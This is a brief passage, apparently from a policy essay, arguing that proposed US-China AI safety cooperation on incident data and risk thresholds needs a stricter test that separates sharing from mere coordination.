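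The agenda's areas of mutual interest, where competitors are supposed to lose little by sharing, still need a stricter test, because sharing requires at least two parties, while most of the agenda needs only what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. If American and Chinese developers have the chance to share incident data or risk thresholds over several years and never do, either they have more to lose than expected, or having little to lose isn't enough to make them share.
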